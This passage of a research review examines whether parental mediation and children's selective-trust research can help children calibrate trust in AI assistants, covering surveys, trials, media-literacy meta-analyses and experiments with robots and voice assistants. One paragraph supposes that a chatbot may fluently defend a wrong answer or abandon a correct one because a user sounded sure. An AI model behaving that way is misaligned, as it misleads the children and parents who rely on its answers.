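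This is some evidence that children who talk about media with their parents tend to be more sceptical, but it doesn't show that they are better at judging what to doubt, because a general measure of scepticism doesn't separate doubt about true claims from doubt about false ones. The difference hardly matters for television adverts, because they exist to sell things and a child can safely ignore most of them. If she were equally distrustful of a reliable AI assistant, she would reject many correct answers.

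Most of the outcomes in the meta-analyses are even less like calibrated trust. Less aggression or less drug use is nearly always better, so researchers can score families on a single scale from bad to good, whereas trust in an assistant can be too high or too low. Mediation research concentrates on harm partly because of how its theorists define the subject. *Bidirectional Within-Family Effects of Restrictive Mediation Practices and Adolescents’ Problematic Social Media Use* (Geurts, Vossen and colleagues, 2024) summarises Clark's version of the theory as saying that parents use various strategies to limit the possible negative effects of media. That description covers wrong answers from an assistant but not right answers that the child rejects.

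EU Kids Online's *How can parents support children's internet safety?* (2012) examined the drawbacks as well as the benefits of parental mediation, using a survey of 25,142 children aged 9 to 16 in 25 countries. Children whose parents restricted their internet use faced fewer online risks but also had fewer online opportunities and skills. Children whose parents actively mediated their use faced less risk and harm, and had more online activities and skills. If the same were true of AI, talking with children about it might avoid some of the trade-off that comes with bans. However, skill at using the internet isn't the same as skill at judging an answer, and parents may find more to talk about with a child who does more online.

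### Restriction and defiance

Restriction might also push children towards what their parents want them to avoid. Ohio State University's *Restricting TV Viewing At Home May Only Lead Teens…* (2003) describes a survey in which Nathanson asked 159 college students about their high-school years and also questioned 138 of their parents, mostly mothers. Students whose parents had restricted violent or sexual programmes felt less positively towards their parents and had watched more of those programmes with friends. Nathanson attributes this to a "forbidden fruit effect", in which banning a programme makes it more appealing. Her advice to ask teenagers questions instead of lecturing them draws on a separate experiment with younger children.

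The survey fits that explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. Parents may have set more rules for teenagers who already sought out such programmes or had friends who watched them. Memory could add to the link, since a student who gets on badly with her parents may recall more of their rules.

Livingstone and Helsper found less sign of defiance among 12- to 17-year-olds. Those who said their parents had banned an online activity were less likely to do it. This held for every activity compared, with correlations from −.09 for playing games to −.32 for buying things. Both findings can be right, because Nathanson asked about viewing with friends, where parents' rules are hard to enforce. A chatbot ban would be easy to evade in the same way, and a teenager who uses one on a friend's phone is unlikely to discuss a doubtful answer at home.

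### Which came first

One of Livingstone and Helsper's results suggests reverse causation, with the child's behaviour changing what the parents do. Teenagers whose parents reported a rule against giving out personal information online were slightly more likely to have given it out (r = +.11). Livingstone and Helsper suggest that some parents may have made the rule after finding out. Teenagers who themselves reported the rule were less likely to have given out personal information (r = −.18). A rule seems to matter more when the child knows about it than when the parent only believes they have set it.

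They also tested whether mediation predicted online risks after accounting for other differences between families. The teenagers' own age, sex, skills and frequency of use explained 28% of the variation in risk. Adding their parents' characteristics and then mediation raised this by no more than one percentage point each. Bans on email, chat and similar activities still predicted slightly less risk, but active co-use didn't. More skilled teenagers ran into more risks, probably in part because they did more online.

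Following families over time gives a better test. Geurts and colleagues surveyed 1,928 Dutch secondary school students, aged 13 on average, and surveyed them again one and two years later. They counted symptoms of problematic social media use, such as being unable to think of anything else, and asked about two kinds of parental restriction. Parents could set standing limits, for example on taking a phone to bed (rule-setting), or tell the teenager to switch off during use (reactive restriction).

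They then compared each teenager with that same teenager's usual level, rather than with other teenagers. When a teenager's symptoms rose, parents set fewer rules a year later and stepped in more often. Changes in either kind of restriction did not predict later symptoms. In these families, the teenagers seem to have influenced their parents' behavior more than the reverse. An ordinary survey could have found the same correlations and led readers to think that nagging causes addiction.

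Geurts and colleagues rightly warn against concluding that limits don't work. The surveys were a year apart, so a rule could help for a month without leaving any trace in the next one. Only 712 students remained by the last wave, mostly because whole schools and classes had dropped out, and those who stayed had started with fewer symptoms. Still, studies that follow the same students over time are rare. Tan, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualization, measurement, predictors, outcomes, and interventions in digital parenting research*, reviewed 31 earlier reviews and described a field that relies on one-off surveys and self-reports from parents or children.

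Warmth between parents and children could also account for both the talk and the outcome. Parents who get on well with their children probably talk more with them about everything, including television. *Parenting and Problematic Social Media Use*, a systematic review, finds more consistent evidence for affection and responsiveness than for internet-specific parenting. *Predicting Adolescents’ Problematic Social Media Use From Profiles of Internet-Specific Parenting Practices* followed teenagers over time and found that supportive parenting in general mattered more than any particular combination of practices. Warmth could make a child more willing to show her parents a strange answer from a chatbot, but it won't help her recognize that the answer is wrong.

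### One name for different behaviour

Researchers don't agree on what belongs in each category of parental mediation. *Reconsidering parental mediation with new media technology* (2025) notes that Len-Ríos and colleagues treated family rules about media as a sign of monitoring, which other researchers often class as active mediation. Shin and Kang counted checking a child's email or social media accounts as restriction. *Are Confident Parents Really Aware of Children’s Online Risks?* cites a review by Kuldas and colleagues of ten mediation questionnaires, which found no consistent support for dividing mediation into any particular number of types.

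A questionnaire that combines rules and how often parents step in into one "restriction" score could easily find no link with symptoms, even if each is related to them. In the first wave of the Dutch study, teenagers with more rules tended to have fewer symptoms (r = −.16), while those whose parents stepped in more often tended to have more (r = +.18). The systematic review of social media use found the same opposing correlations across earlier studies, which may help explain why the meta-analyses disagree about restriction.

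The categories also overlap within families. In Wang's European data, restriction and supportive mediation correlated at .40, and each correlated with monitoring at just over .5. Parents who make rules also tend to talk with their children, so a benefit that a survey links to talk may come partly from the rules.

### Whether the pattern is still informative

Some researchers reply that how parents talk or make rules matters more than how often they do so. They draw on self-determination theory, the view that people do well when they have some choice, feel capable and feel connected to others. A parent can support a teenager's autonomy by explaining rules and encouraging her to explore, or can control her with unexplained bans and secret checks. If one approach helps and the other does harm, the average across both can be close to zero even though parents have a real effect.

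*Developing and validating the Perceived Parental Media Mediation Scale* (2013) introduced a questionnaire that asks 10- to 14-year-olds how often their parents restrict or discuss media and, separately, whether they do so in an autonomy-supportive, controlling or inconsistent way. The styles had the expected links with family conflict and with good and bad behaviour in a first study of 761 children and a second that surveyed 499 of them again.

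The idea could plausibly apply to trust. A child who hears "don't use it for exam dates, because it may have last year's" can apply that reason to train times and opening hours, whereas the rule alone covers only exam dates. But the 2013 results concern conflict and behaviour, and the direction of influence is uncertain here too, because it is easier to reason calmly with a child who rarely causes trouble.

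Other results complicate the advice to be sparing with rules. Mayen and Camerini, whom Wang cites, followed 717 Swiss adolescents and found that those with moderately involved parents felt less autonomous than those whose parents both enforced rules and engaged with them. Teenagers may feel freer with clear rules than with vague ones.

Wang's own analysis of 9,881 young people in six countries suggests that some parental involvement may matter more than the exact amount. The analysis grouped them by how much restriction and supportive mediation they reported. About 40% had disengaged parents, 35% had moderately involved parents and 24% had parents who did a lot of both. Those with disengaged parents reported lower well-being than the other two groups, which differed less consistently from each other. Group membership accounted for only 0.8% to 2.3% of the variation, and unhappy teenagers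 may also be more likely to describe their parents as uninvolved.

The share of young people with disengaged parents rose from 35.5% to 53.6% over two years. If the same happens with AI, many parents will disengage at the ages when teenagers use chatbots most.

The contrast that Chen and Shi found is probably the most useful part of this research for calibration, because it gives a reason to expect talk and rules to have different effects. Restricting use can reduce the number of wrong answers a child sees. Talk might change what she does with the answers she still sees, and Austin's survey is consistent with that. Neither source shows that she gets better at telling which answers are wrong.

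### Programmes that train parents

Randomised trials avoid the problem of which came first, because chance decides which parents get the training. *Effect of Digital Safety Interventions on Parental Practices in Safeguarding Children's Digital Activities* (Zgambo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 studies, six of them randomised, of programmes on cyberbullying, screen time and gaming. The programmes lasted from a single session to nine weeks.

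Five of the trials, with 1,091 participants, measured children's screen time. It averaged 0.47 standard deviations lower in the trained families than in the comparison families (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.85). At that difference, a typical child in the programme would have less screen time than about 68% of the comparison children. This corresponds to a correlation of roughly −.23, far stronger than the links in Collier and colleagues' surveys.

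There are reasons to doubt that figure. Trials that compared trained parents with parents on a waiting list found reductions of 0.59 to 1.22 standard deviations, while the one that used standard care as its comparison found a reduction of 0.05. Three further studies without randomisation found an average increase, but the estimate was too uncertain to mean much. When Zgambo and colleagues combined all eight studies, they found a significant reduction only when they left out one very small study by Sadeghi and colleagues.

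The programmes improved parents' knowledge or awareness in several studies, and in the largest study parents also became more confident that they could reduce screen time. Their behaviour changed much less. Parents in one programme did more to limit their children's screen time immediately afterwards, but the difference was no longer significant two months later. In another, parents cut their own screen time. A programme that covered television and gaming produced no detectable change in parents' rules, their monitoring of gaming, the example they set or how often they explained things to their children.

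A course that taught parents where AI assistants go wrong could have the same problem. Parents might pass a test at the end and still say nothing new to their children at home. Even if they did talk more, researchers would still have to test whether the children judged answers any better. The programmes in this review measured screen time, gaming and cyberbullying instead.

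## Experiments in which an adult comments on media or shares it with a child

Nathanson's advice to question older children rather than lecture them comes from a randomised experiment. Because children are assigned at random to hear the adult or not, the experiment avoids the main weakness of the surveys, in which parents decided when to talk. The two groups have roughly equal numbers of worried parents, careful parents and stubborn children, so a later difference too large to be luck must come from what the adult did.

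In the invented example from the discussion of surveys, half of 1,000 students copied AI answers unchecked. A talk persuaded one in four of the copiers who heard it to stop, but it looked harmful because parents gave it mostly to copiers. If a coin toss had decided who got the talk, each group of 500 would have started with about 250 copiers. The talk would have persuaded about 62 copiers in its group to stop, so 38% of that group would still have copied, compared with 50% of the other group, and the results would have correctly shown that the talk helped.

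Experimenters get this clarity by choosing the medium, the comment and often the adult, so a result may not apply to what parents say at home.

### Statements and questions

Nathanson and Mong-Shan Yang published the experiment in 2003. According to Ohio State University, they showed 103 children aged 5 to 12 a five-minute edited episode of a children's programme in which three superheroes used violence against their enemies for a good cause. During four ten-second pauses, a researcher watching with the children commented on the violence, either in statements (for example, that real people don't behave like the characters) or in questions. The children then spent 15 minutes on a questionnaire.

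Younger children who heard the statements thought less of the programme, as intended, but older children who heard them thought more of it. When the researcher asked questions instead, the older children's opinion fell slightly.

That is a striking result for 40 seconds of commentary, but it rests on only 103 children. If they were split evenly across two age groups and three conditions (statements, questions and no comment), each of the six groups had about 17 children. Comparing two groups that small reliably detects only differences of about one standard deviation, so the slight effect of questions could easily be due to chance. The reversal among older children also needs to be tested again with a larger sample.

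The children's opinion of the programme is also quite different from trust. A ten-year-old can enjoy a superhero fight while knowing that it's unrealistic, or believe everything a chatbot tells her even though she dislikes it.

The adult in the experiment was a researcher the children didn't know. A parent's remark may influence children more, or irritate them more. Parents may also not comment at all. *Exploring the influences of educational television and parent-child discussions* describes an experiment with 93 White American children aged 5 to 7 and their parents, which aimed to improve the children's attitudes towards Black people. Families were randomly assigned to one of four groups. One group watched five educational videos in a week, one watched and discussed them, one had the discussions without the videos, and one did neither. That study's researcher gave the discussion groups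 a list of topics.

Nearly half of the parents in those groups admitted that they had only briefly mentioned some of the topics, and only 10% reported talking in more depth. The children's attitudes didn't improve significantly, but those in the discussion groups became more aware of what their parents thought. Race is an unusually awkward subject, and most parents would find it easier to talk about a chatbot's mistakes. Still, a child could similarly learn that her mother distrusts ChatGPT without getting any better at judging its answers.

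### Facts and judgements

An adult can comment on media by giving information ("the advert makes the toy look bigger than it is"), which researchers call factual mediation, or by passing judgement ("what a stupid advert"), which they call evaluative mediation. Nathanson, at Ohio State University, compared the two approaches for violent television in 2004, and a later experiment with 206 children aged 5 to 10 compared them for television advertising.

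Both kinds of comment made the children less susceptible to commercials, apparently in different ways. Factual comments increased the children's knowledge of advertising and made them more sceptical of it, while evaluative comments made them like the commercials less. Both worked for children older than six, but younger children had difficulty using either.

How the comments worked is less certain than their overall effects. Children were randomly assigned to hear different comments, but not to learn more or become more sceptical, so the evidence on those steps is again correlational. Because a child loses little by doubting every advert, the experiment also can't show whether facts or judgements from an adult would help her spot the wrong answers of an assistant that is usually correct.

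Facts may do better at that, because they can show which answers are doubtful, but they have to be relevant to the decision. *Do children's cognitive advertising defenses reduce their desire for advertised products* reports a survey of 296 children aged 8 to 12, which asked whether they recognised adverts and whether they understood that adverts aim to sell and to persuade. Children who saw more television advertising tended to want more of the advertised kinds of product. Only understanding the intent to persuade weakened that link. If AI is similar, a child who can explain that a chatbot is a computer program may be no better protected from its errors, because that fact applies equally to its correct answers.

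### Reactance and the age pattern

Nathanson thinks the statements backfired because older children found them condescending. Psychologists call this reactance, meaning resistance to being told what to think. This explanation fits the age pattern, since older children are forming their own views and have more reason to defend them. It also fits the result for questions, which leave the conclusion to the child. The pauses can't explain the backlash, because the questions interrupted the programme too.

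The advertising experiment fits the reactance explanation less well. Its older children responded as intended when adults criticised commercials, and the youngest were the hardest to influence. Perhaps ten-year-olds are too young to show much reactance, since Nathanson and Yang's oldest children were 12. If a strong, general reactance grows through adolescence, teenagers should be even harder to teach. But Jeong, Cho and Hwang (2012), in *Media Literacy Interventions*, pooled 51 programmes that taught people to analyse media and found that the effects did not vary with the age of the audience. This could be because students resent a lesson less than a running commentary on their favourite show.

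Explanations that don't involve resentment are also possible. Pointing out the violence might have drawn the older children's attention to the part they enjoyed most. A question might work because the child has to come up with her own reason, which she then finds more convincing than an adult's. *A Test of Competing Cognitive Explanations for the Boomerang Effect* (Byrne, 2009) compared explanations for why attempts to disrupt media-induced aggression can backfire, so researchers have long considered alternatives to reactance.

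Praise would be a good test of whether older children resist whatever an adult tells them to think (reactance). If they do, hearing that a programme is excellent should make them like it less. Nathanson, in *Parental Mediation of Media Effects*, cites a 2000 survey by Austin and colleagues that points the other way. Children were less critical of television when their parents said positive things about it. The study has the usual limitations of a survey, but it doesn't support reactance. Older children may object more to criticism of something they enjoy than to adults' opinions in general.

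Whichever of these explanations is right, asking older children questions is probably sensible. Asking "how would it know that?" is less risky than telling a child that the chatbot is wrong, particularly if the parent hasn't checked.

### Whether media literacy lessons teach discrimination

The experiments on violence and advertising included no true claims that children could reject by mistake. Older research on media literacy, the ability to analyse and evaluate media messages, often had the same gap, though newer studies increasingly include true claims. Jeong and colleagues found that media literacy programmes had an average benefit of 0.37 standard deviations, so the typical participant scored better than about 64% of people who hadn't been taught. But that average combines knowledge, behaviour, attitudes and criticism of the media, and it counts more criticism as a benefit whether or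 not the criticism is deserved. Programmes with more sessions worked better, while those with more components worked less well, which is a reason not to try to cover everything about AI in one session.

*Combatting the Misinformation Crisis* (Droog, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 80 experiments on lessons against misinformation. For the 67 that allowed a suitable comparison, it counts how often a lesson made people significantly better or worse at three tasks.

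| What people judged | Better | Worse | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information | 40 | 0 | 11 |
| True information | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| True against false (discernment) | 9 | 0 | 2 |

Lessons usually appear to work when the test contains only false claims, but they worsened judgments of true claims about half the time. The experiments in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* found the same pattern in the United States and Poland, where fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation mostly reduced belief in both false and true claims. The effects in Hong Kong were in the same direction but weren't statistically significant.

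The bottom row of the table is more encouraging. So is *Media Literacy Interventions Improve Resilience to Misinformation* (Huang, Jia and Yu, 2024), a meta-analysis of 49 experiments with 81,155 participants, which found that lessons reduced belief in misinformation by 0.27 standard deviations and improved discernment by 0.76. The improvement in discernment may not reflect better discrimination, however. If researchers calculate discernment as belief in true claims minus belief in false ones, a change in response bias alone can increase it.

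Suppose a credulous reader believes 98% of true headlines and 84% of false ones, a gap of 14 percentage points. After a lesson, she believes 69% of the true ones and 31% of the false ones, a gap of 38 points. Her d', which measures how well she tells true headlines from false ones, is about 1 both times, so the lesson has only made her harder to convince. She will still make fewer mistakes overall if half the headlines are false.

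Researchers have argued over whether *Bad News*, an online game in which players take the role of someone spreading misinformation, helps people tell true news from false or only makes them more sceptical. The game is a form of inoculation, which exposes people to a weakened dose of manipulation so that they resist it later. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham re-analysed the available experiments with signal detection methods. According to *Re-examining the bad news game*, they found that in all but two cases players became more likely to call news false without getting better at telling true from false. In one experiment with 198 people, players shifted towards calling news false by 0.47 standard deviations, while their ability to tell true from false improved by only 0.09, which could have been chance.

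Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) disagree. Their re-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, quotes their conclusion that this happened "without inducing response bias", and notes that the earlier re-analysis covered just eight studies. The larger analysis deserves more weight, even though one of its co-authors, Sander van der Linden, also worked on the original study of *Bad News*. But a given game may not work on new material. *Re-examining the bad news game* tested players on Indian headlines and found no evidence of better discrimination.

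People don't seem to be too trusting of news, so a lesson that only makes them more suspicious of it may not help. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people rated true news as much more accurate than false news (a difference of 1.12 standard deviations). They were also slightly better at doubting false news than at believing true news. The analysis suggests that people who fall for false news often lack motivation more than skill.

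Media literacy tests provide some of that motivation by asking people directly whether a claim is true. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) point out that inoculated people recognise manipulative techniques well when a researcher asks about them, but it is unclear whether they notice them unprompted. When a child uses an assistant alone, nobody prompts them to question what it says.

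The effects may not last, either. Of the 80 experiments that Droog and colleagues reviewed, 65 measured the results immediately after the lesson. In the few that measured them later, some lessons still helped people spot misinformation after five weeks or three months, and others had stopped working within one or two weeks. Most of the experiments took place online with samples of the general population, so the results may not apply to a class of 12-year-olds, although Jeong and colleagues' finding that age made no difference is some reason to think they do.

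### Watching and using media together

An adult can also use media together with a child. Taylor, Sala and colleagues (2024), in *Does adult-child co-use during digital media use improve children's learning*, combined 100 effect sizes from 17 studies of 1,288 children up to age 6. Children who used media with an adult learned slightly more from it, by 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.34). This means the typical child with an adult does better than about 58% of the comparison children. After adjusting for the chance that studies with disappointing results go unpublished, Taylor and colleagues estimated the true effect at about 0.15 standard deviations.

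Even that may overstate the benefit. They judged 16 of the 17 studies to have a high risk of bias in at least one respect. The average benefit was roughly zero (−0.09) on standardised tests and 0.35 on other tests, many of which were presumably based on the material the child had just seen. This difference was no longer significant once they removed a few extreme results.

In eight of the 17 studies, the adult was a researcher following a script, and in five of the nine with parents, the parents had a script or instructions about what to discuss. The comparison children watched alone or with an adult who said nothing, so the benefit seems to come mostly from talk during shared use. The children typically learned words, letters or the plot of a story. One experiment tested whether 80 children, aged four and a half on average, understood when characters and real people were lying, which is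 a little closer to judging a source. Thirteen of the studies used recorded video, and only one used a touchscreen app.

Silent co-use has also worried researchers because a child who sees her father watch a programme without objecting may conclude that he approves of it. Communication Currents' *How Did Parents Criticize, Restrict, and Co-view News Coverage* (2018) reports that scholars generally regard coviewing as "implicit endorsement of media content by parents". In the surveys Nathanson reviews, children whose parents watched with them were more likely to think television realistic, to hold gender stereotypes and to learn aggression from it.

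Nathanson considers it unclear whether children's attitudes explain these links. Parents who like television also watch more of it with their children, and they may say how much they like it, so the children may not be responding to silence. One experiment separated parents' silence from their liking for television. Preschoolers watched violent film scenes alone, with a parent who discussed them, or with a parent who didn't, and researchers then filmed ten minutes of group play. The three groups did not differ significantly in aggression. Ten minutes of play is a crude measure, and aggression is different from belief, but the result gives no sign that a parent's silence did harm.

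If silence does signal approval, the risk depends on what the family is looking at. A father who nods along to an assistant's account of yesterday's news takes a bigger risk than one who nods along to its explanation of photosynthesis, which is very probably right.

Mathers, Kolancali and colleagues, in *Features of digital media which influence social interactions between adults and children*, pooled 15 experiments with 627 parent–child pairs. They found that conversation prompts built into e-books increased or improved the talk between parents and children by 0.84 to 0.99 standard deviations, a large effect. Similar prompts in an app for creative play had no effect. Researchers have not yet established that children learn more as a result of the e-book prompts.

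### From a paused programme to a private conversation

Nathanson and Yang knew what would be on the screen at each pause, so they could write a fitting comment in advance. A parent who has seen a television episode also knows what her child will see, because the episode is the same for every viewer. A chatbot composes its answer to what each child types, so the answers differ. Parents can prepare general remarks about chatbots, but they can comment on a particular answer only if they see it.

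Parents mostly don't see how their children use AI assistants. *Fancying the New Rich and Famous*, a study of adolescents and social media influencers, notes that sharing media is rare and hard to arrange when children use personal devices. Berkane and colleagues add that parents tend to think of AI as a tool for learning and overlook its other uses. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) argues that parents who don't understand how their children use chatbots can't imagine realistic cases or express well-founded concerns. Such parents are likely to fall back on "don't trust it", a critical statement that applies to every answer. Nathanson and Yang's evidence suggests that an older child may react badly to a critical statement, and the media literacy experiments suggest that a warning about every answer could lead her to reject some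 correct ones.

A general comment is also easier to dismiss when the AI's replies are tailored to the child. "Real people don't act like that" plainly applies to superheroes, but "it makes things up" may seem irrelevant to a girl reading a reply that uses her friend's name and refers to a detail she mentioned last week.

Unlike a television, a chatbot can reply to a parent's criticism. If a mother says a date is wrong, her son can type in her objection. The assistant may admit a mistake or support a correct answer with a source, which helps them both. It may also defend a wrong date fluently, or abandon a right one because she sounded sure. Neither the researcher in Nathanson and Yang's experiment nor the adults in the advertising study faced such replies. If reactance is real, a flat statement from a parent might even lead a teenager to ask the assistant whether the parent is right.

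An assistant's ability to respond could also help the adult. It could ask a child how she might check an answer, or suggest a question for her to discuss with her father, much as the e-book prompts do. Mathers and colleagues describe an experiment by Korat and Shneor in which preschoolers read an e-book with or without a built-in dictionary, and with or without their mothers. Children with both the dictionary and their mothers learned the most words, and those with only the dictionary learned more than those with only their mothers. The mothers also explained words better when the book had the dictionary.

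Asking a well-timed question is probably the technique from these experiments that transfers best to AI assistants, because a parent can do it without knowing the answer. But a child who uses an assistant alone will have to remember to ask the question herself. There is little evidence that an adult's comments still work when the adult is absent. Nathanson's encyclopedia entry cites her own 1997 survey, in which children whose parents criticised television were less likely to learn aggression from violent programmes, even ones they watched without their parents. But this could also be because those children or their families were calmer to begin with.

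## Laboratory studies of whether children believe machines or adults

For about 20 years, psychologists have studied how children use signs such as past accuracy to decide whom to believe, which they call selective trust. They first tested children with pairs of people, and later with robots, voice assistants and the internet. Most of the children in these experiments were under eight and few of the machines were chatbots, so the results are only indirect evidence about a teenager using ChatGPT.

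### How the experiments work

*Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the classic version of the experiment. A child first watches two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. Both people then offer new information, and the child chooses whose to accept. From about age four, children tend to believe the person who was right before.

The British Psychological Society describes a version with two robots. In a video, one robot correctly named things such as a hairbrush and a teddy bear, and the other got every name wrong. The child then saw strange plastic objects and said which robot she would ask for help with their names. One robot called an object a "gobi", the other called it a "danu", and the child chose the name she thought was right. She couldn't draw on her own knowledge because the names were invented. If children ignored how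 accurate the robots had been, each robot would get about half of the choices.

A child who picks the accurate robot shows a kind of calibrated trust, but in sources rather than in individual answers. Because the names are invented, she cannot tell a single robot's right answers from its wrong ones. A forced choice also shows only which source she trusts more, and she might not trust either much. Some researchers therefore show each child one source and record whether she accepts what it tells her.

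Children judge a source by other signs when they know nothing about its record. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers sided with the more confident of two speakers 59% of the time, but only about 40% of the time when they had already heard that speaker make mistakes. *The Quantity-Competence Presumption* (Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro, 2026) tested 225 children aged 4 to 11 in and around Paris. One puppet made empty statements such as "a dibleur is a dibleur", while another said that a dibleur was a bird. Children preferred to learn from the second puppet even though they had no idea whether it was right, but not when its claims were obviously false.

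A chatbot's answers are usually confident and detailed, so they would score well on these signs whether or not they were correct. If children judge machines as they judged the puppets, they may also put more trust in an assistant that guesses than in one that declines to answer. Research by Silvia Lovato, described in a 2019 MIT Technology Review article, hints at this. She found that children liked to test voice assistants with questions about unicorns and other fantasy creatures. The assistants often replied that they didn't know, which made them seem less trustworthy to the children. It would be unfortunate if children learned to distrust such replies, since declining to answer is one way the better current models avoid mistakes.

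### Voice assistants, the internet and teachers

In the largest recent comparison, *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments over Zoom with 310 American children aged 4 to 6. Each child chose whichever of Alexa, Siri and Google Home they knew most about, then said whether they would ask that assistant or a person about five topics, such as how fish breathe underwater. The person was another child in the first experiment and a teacher in the second.

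The researcher next read out an explanation from each source and asked the child which one they liked. One source always gave a real explanation (fish take oxygen from water through their gills) and the other a circular one (fish breathe under the water and don't live on land). The assistant was the source of the real explanations for half of the children.

Children preferred to ask the assistant rather than the other child or the teacher, and they also preferred its explanations. The quality of the explanations made little difference in the experiment with another child. It mattered more in the experiment with a teacher, where children were more likely to side with the teacher when she gave the real explanations. In that case, they were also evenly split on whether she or the assistant was better at answering science questions, instead of favoring the assistant.

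This is weaker evidence about trusted adults than it first appears. The "teacher" was a picture of an unnamed person, whereas the assistant was the one the child knew best. Neither source had a record of accuracy. The circular explanations weren't false, and one of them (planes fly because they go fast enough to stay in the air) is arguably about as good as the alternative. Children said which explanation they liked rather than which was right, and the most common reason they gave in the teacher experiment was "I don't know". Haber and colleagues acknowledge the difference in familiarity, and add that children may have guessed the study was about the assistants and felt they should choose them.

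They also describe a smaller experiment in which about 30 children aged 5 and 6 preferred to ask an Amazon Echo about obscure animals but were no more likely to believe its answers than a person's.

Popular accounts often cite an earlier Chinese study as evidence that children trust teachers more than machines. The study, *Who do I believe* (Wang, Tong and Danovitch, 2019), compared the internet with teachers and other children, and did not test a voice assistant. MIT Technology Review reported that the children, aged 5 to 8, overwhelmingly trusted the teacher, even when the teacher was wrong. *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy* (Guerrero, Sebastián-Enesco and colleagues, 2020) describes the study in more detail and is probably more reliable. It reports that children of all ages showed no preference between the teacher and the internet on science and history questions, such as how long Mars takes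 to orbit the sun. Older children favoured the teacher, but only on trivia, such as which of two colours Americans like best.

Guerrero and colleagues' own study in Spain is unusual because the children knew the adult. They gave booklets of science questions to 57 second graders (age seven), 57 fifth graders (age ten) and 57 university students. Each question came with two answers, one attributed to the participants' real science teacher, shown with her photograph, and the other to a specialist website. The second graders chose each source about equally often. The fifth graders chose the teacher about 66% of the time and the university students about 63%, but most of the children didn't stick to one source even across the first two questions.

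### Facts, personal matters and health

Children's preference between a voice assistant and a person changes when the questions are personal. In *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants*, 80 children aged 4 to 5 or 7 to 8 heard an assistant and a person answer several kinds of question. The older children trusted the assistant more on facts and the person more on personal information. Streble, Gregg and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern among older children in *Phone a Friend or Ask Alexa*. The younger children in that study had no preference on lasting facts but trusted the device more on personal ones, so Streble and colleagues concluded that younger children need more guidance from adults.

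In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, a student research abstract from the University of Michigan, Murugavel and Girouard asked 125 children aged 7 to 14 whom they would rather ask about their own health. The children chose a grown-up over a chatbot in 60% of cases and a doctor over a chatbot in 98%. They also chose the doctor over the grown-up in 96%, so expertise mattered more to them than whether the source was human. Some explained their choice by the source's credibility, others by what machines can do or how comfortable they felt with a person. The children never heard any answers from these sources. "A grown-up" could also be anyone, so children might choose their own mother over a chatbot more than 60% of the time.

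Children don't always choose the source they trust most. In *Children's learning preferences for platforms and human informants*, Goldstein, Gattei and Calero (2026) asked 123 Argentine fourth and fifth graders how they would learn about earthquakes and about "blickets", a word they were unlikely to know. The children chose what the researchers called platforms, which included books as well as Google, in 74% of cases, yet they rated people as more trustworthy. Perhaps a search engine is quicker, or they didn't want to bother anyone.

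| Study | Children | Sources compared | Questions | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haber and colleagues | 143 aged 4–6, US | Voice assistant, another child | Science | Assistant |
| Haber and colleagues | 167 aged 4–6, US | Voice assistant, teacher | Science | Assistant |
| Wang, Tong and Danovitch | Aged 5–8, China | Internet, teacher | Science and history | None |
| Guerrero and colleagues | 114 aged about 7 or 10, Spain | Website, own teacher | Science | None at 7, teacher at 10 |
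| Murugavel and Girouard | 125 aged 7–14, US | Chatbot, grown-up | Own health | Grown-up (60%) |
| Murugavel and Girouard | 125 aged 7–14, US | Chatbot, doctor | Own health | Doctor (98%) |
| Goldstein and colleagues | 123 fourth and fifth graders, Argentina | Books or Google, people | Learning about a topic | Books or Google (74%) |

### Why the results differ

The topic of the question is the best-supported explanation for whether children trust a machine or a person, because the same children chose differently for different kinds of question. At least from about age seven, they tend to trust machines on facts about the world and people on personal matters.

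Age alone doesn't explain much. In the voice-assistant study, older children leaned further towards the machine on facts, but older children in Spain leaned further towards the teacher. Haber and colleagues report that six-year-olds favoured the teacher more than four-year-olds did, but their confidence intervals are also compatible with no difference.

Familiarity probably matters too. Children favored the assistant most when they had picked the one they knew and the teacher was a stranger, and they favored the teacher more when she was their own. Haber and colleagues argue that familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because other research shows children preferring assistants only for some subjects. That seems right, although their own experiments covered only science.

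The effects of country and date can't be separated from those of other differences between the studies. The Chinese and Spanish researchers tested children's trust in the internet in 2019 and 2020, and Haber and colleagues tested trust in voice assistants with American children several years later. Children may have come to trust machines more in that time, or a talking device may appeal to them more than a picture of a web page. To find out, researchers would need to run the same experiment in several countries and repeat it over the years.

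Children don't reliably believe a trusted adult over a machine on factual questions. Whether they should depends on who is more often right. Suppose an assistant answers 95 of 100 factual questions correctly and a father answers 80, and that their mistakes are unrelated. The assistant will be right and the father wrong on 19 questions, and the reverse will be true on four. A child who always believes her father will be wrong on 19 of those 23 questions.

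The father would do much better if he objected only when he was sure, and he is presumably more reliable than any chatbot about when Grandma is coming. Older children who trust machines on facts and people on personal matters are therefore being fairly sensible. Simply persuading them to believe adults more would make them rely less on AI, but it wouldn't make them better at judging whom to trust.

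### What mistakes do to trust

Very young children seem to forgive mistakes more readily from people than from machines. *Robots vs. humans* (2023), a release from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, describes an experiment by Li and Yow with children aged 3 to 5. Each child met either a person or a robot, which named familiar objects correctly or incorrectly and then offered new names. Children accepted new names from an accurate person or robot. Children under about four and a half were more willing to learn from an inaccurate person than from an inaccurate robot. Older children distrusted both.

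*Living in a digital ecology* (Geng, Zeng and Huang, 2025) reports a similar result among 180 Chinese preschoolers, who were four years old on average. The children trusted voice assistants and robots according to their past accuracy, but trusted people even after those people had made mistakes.

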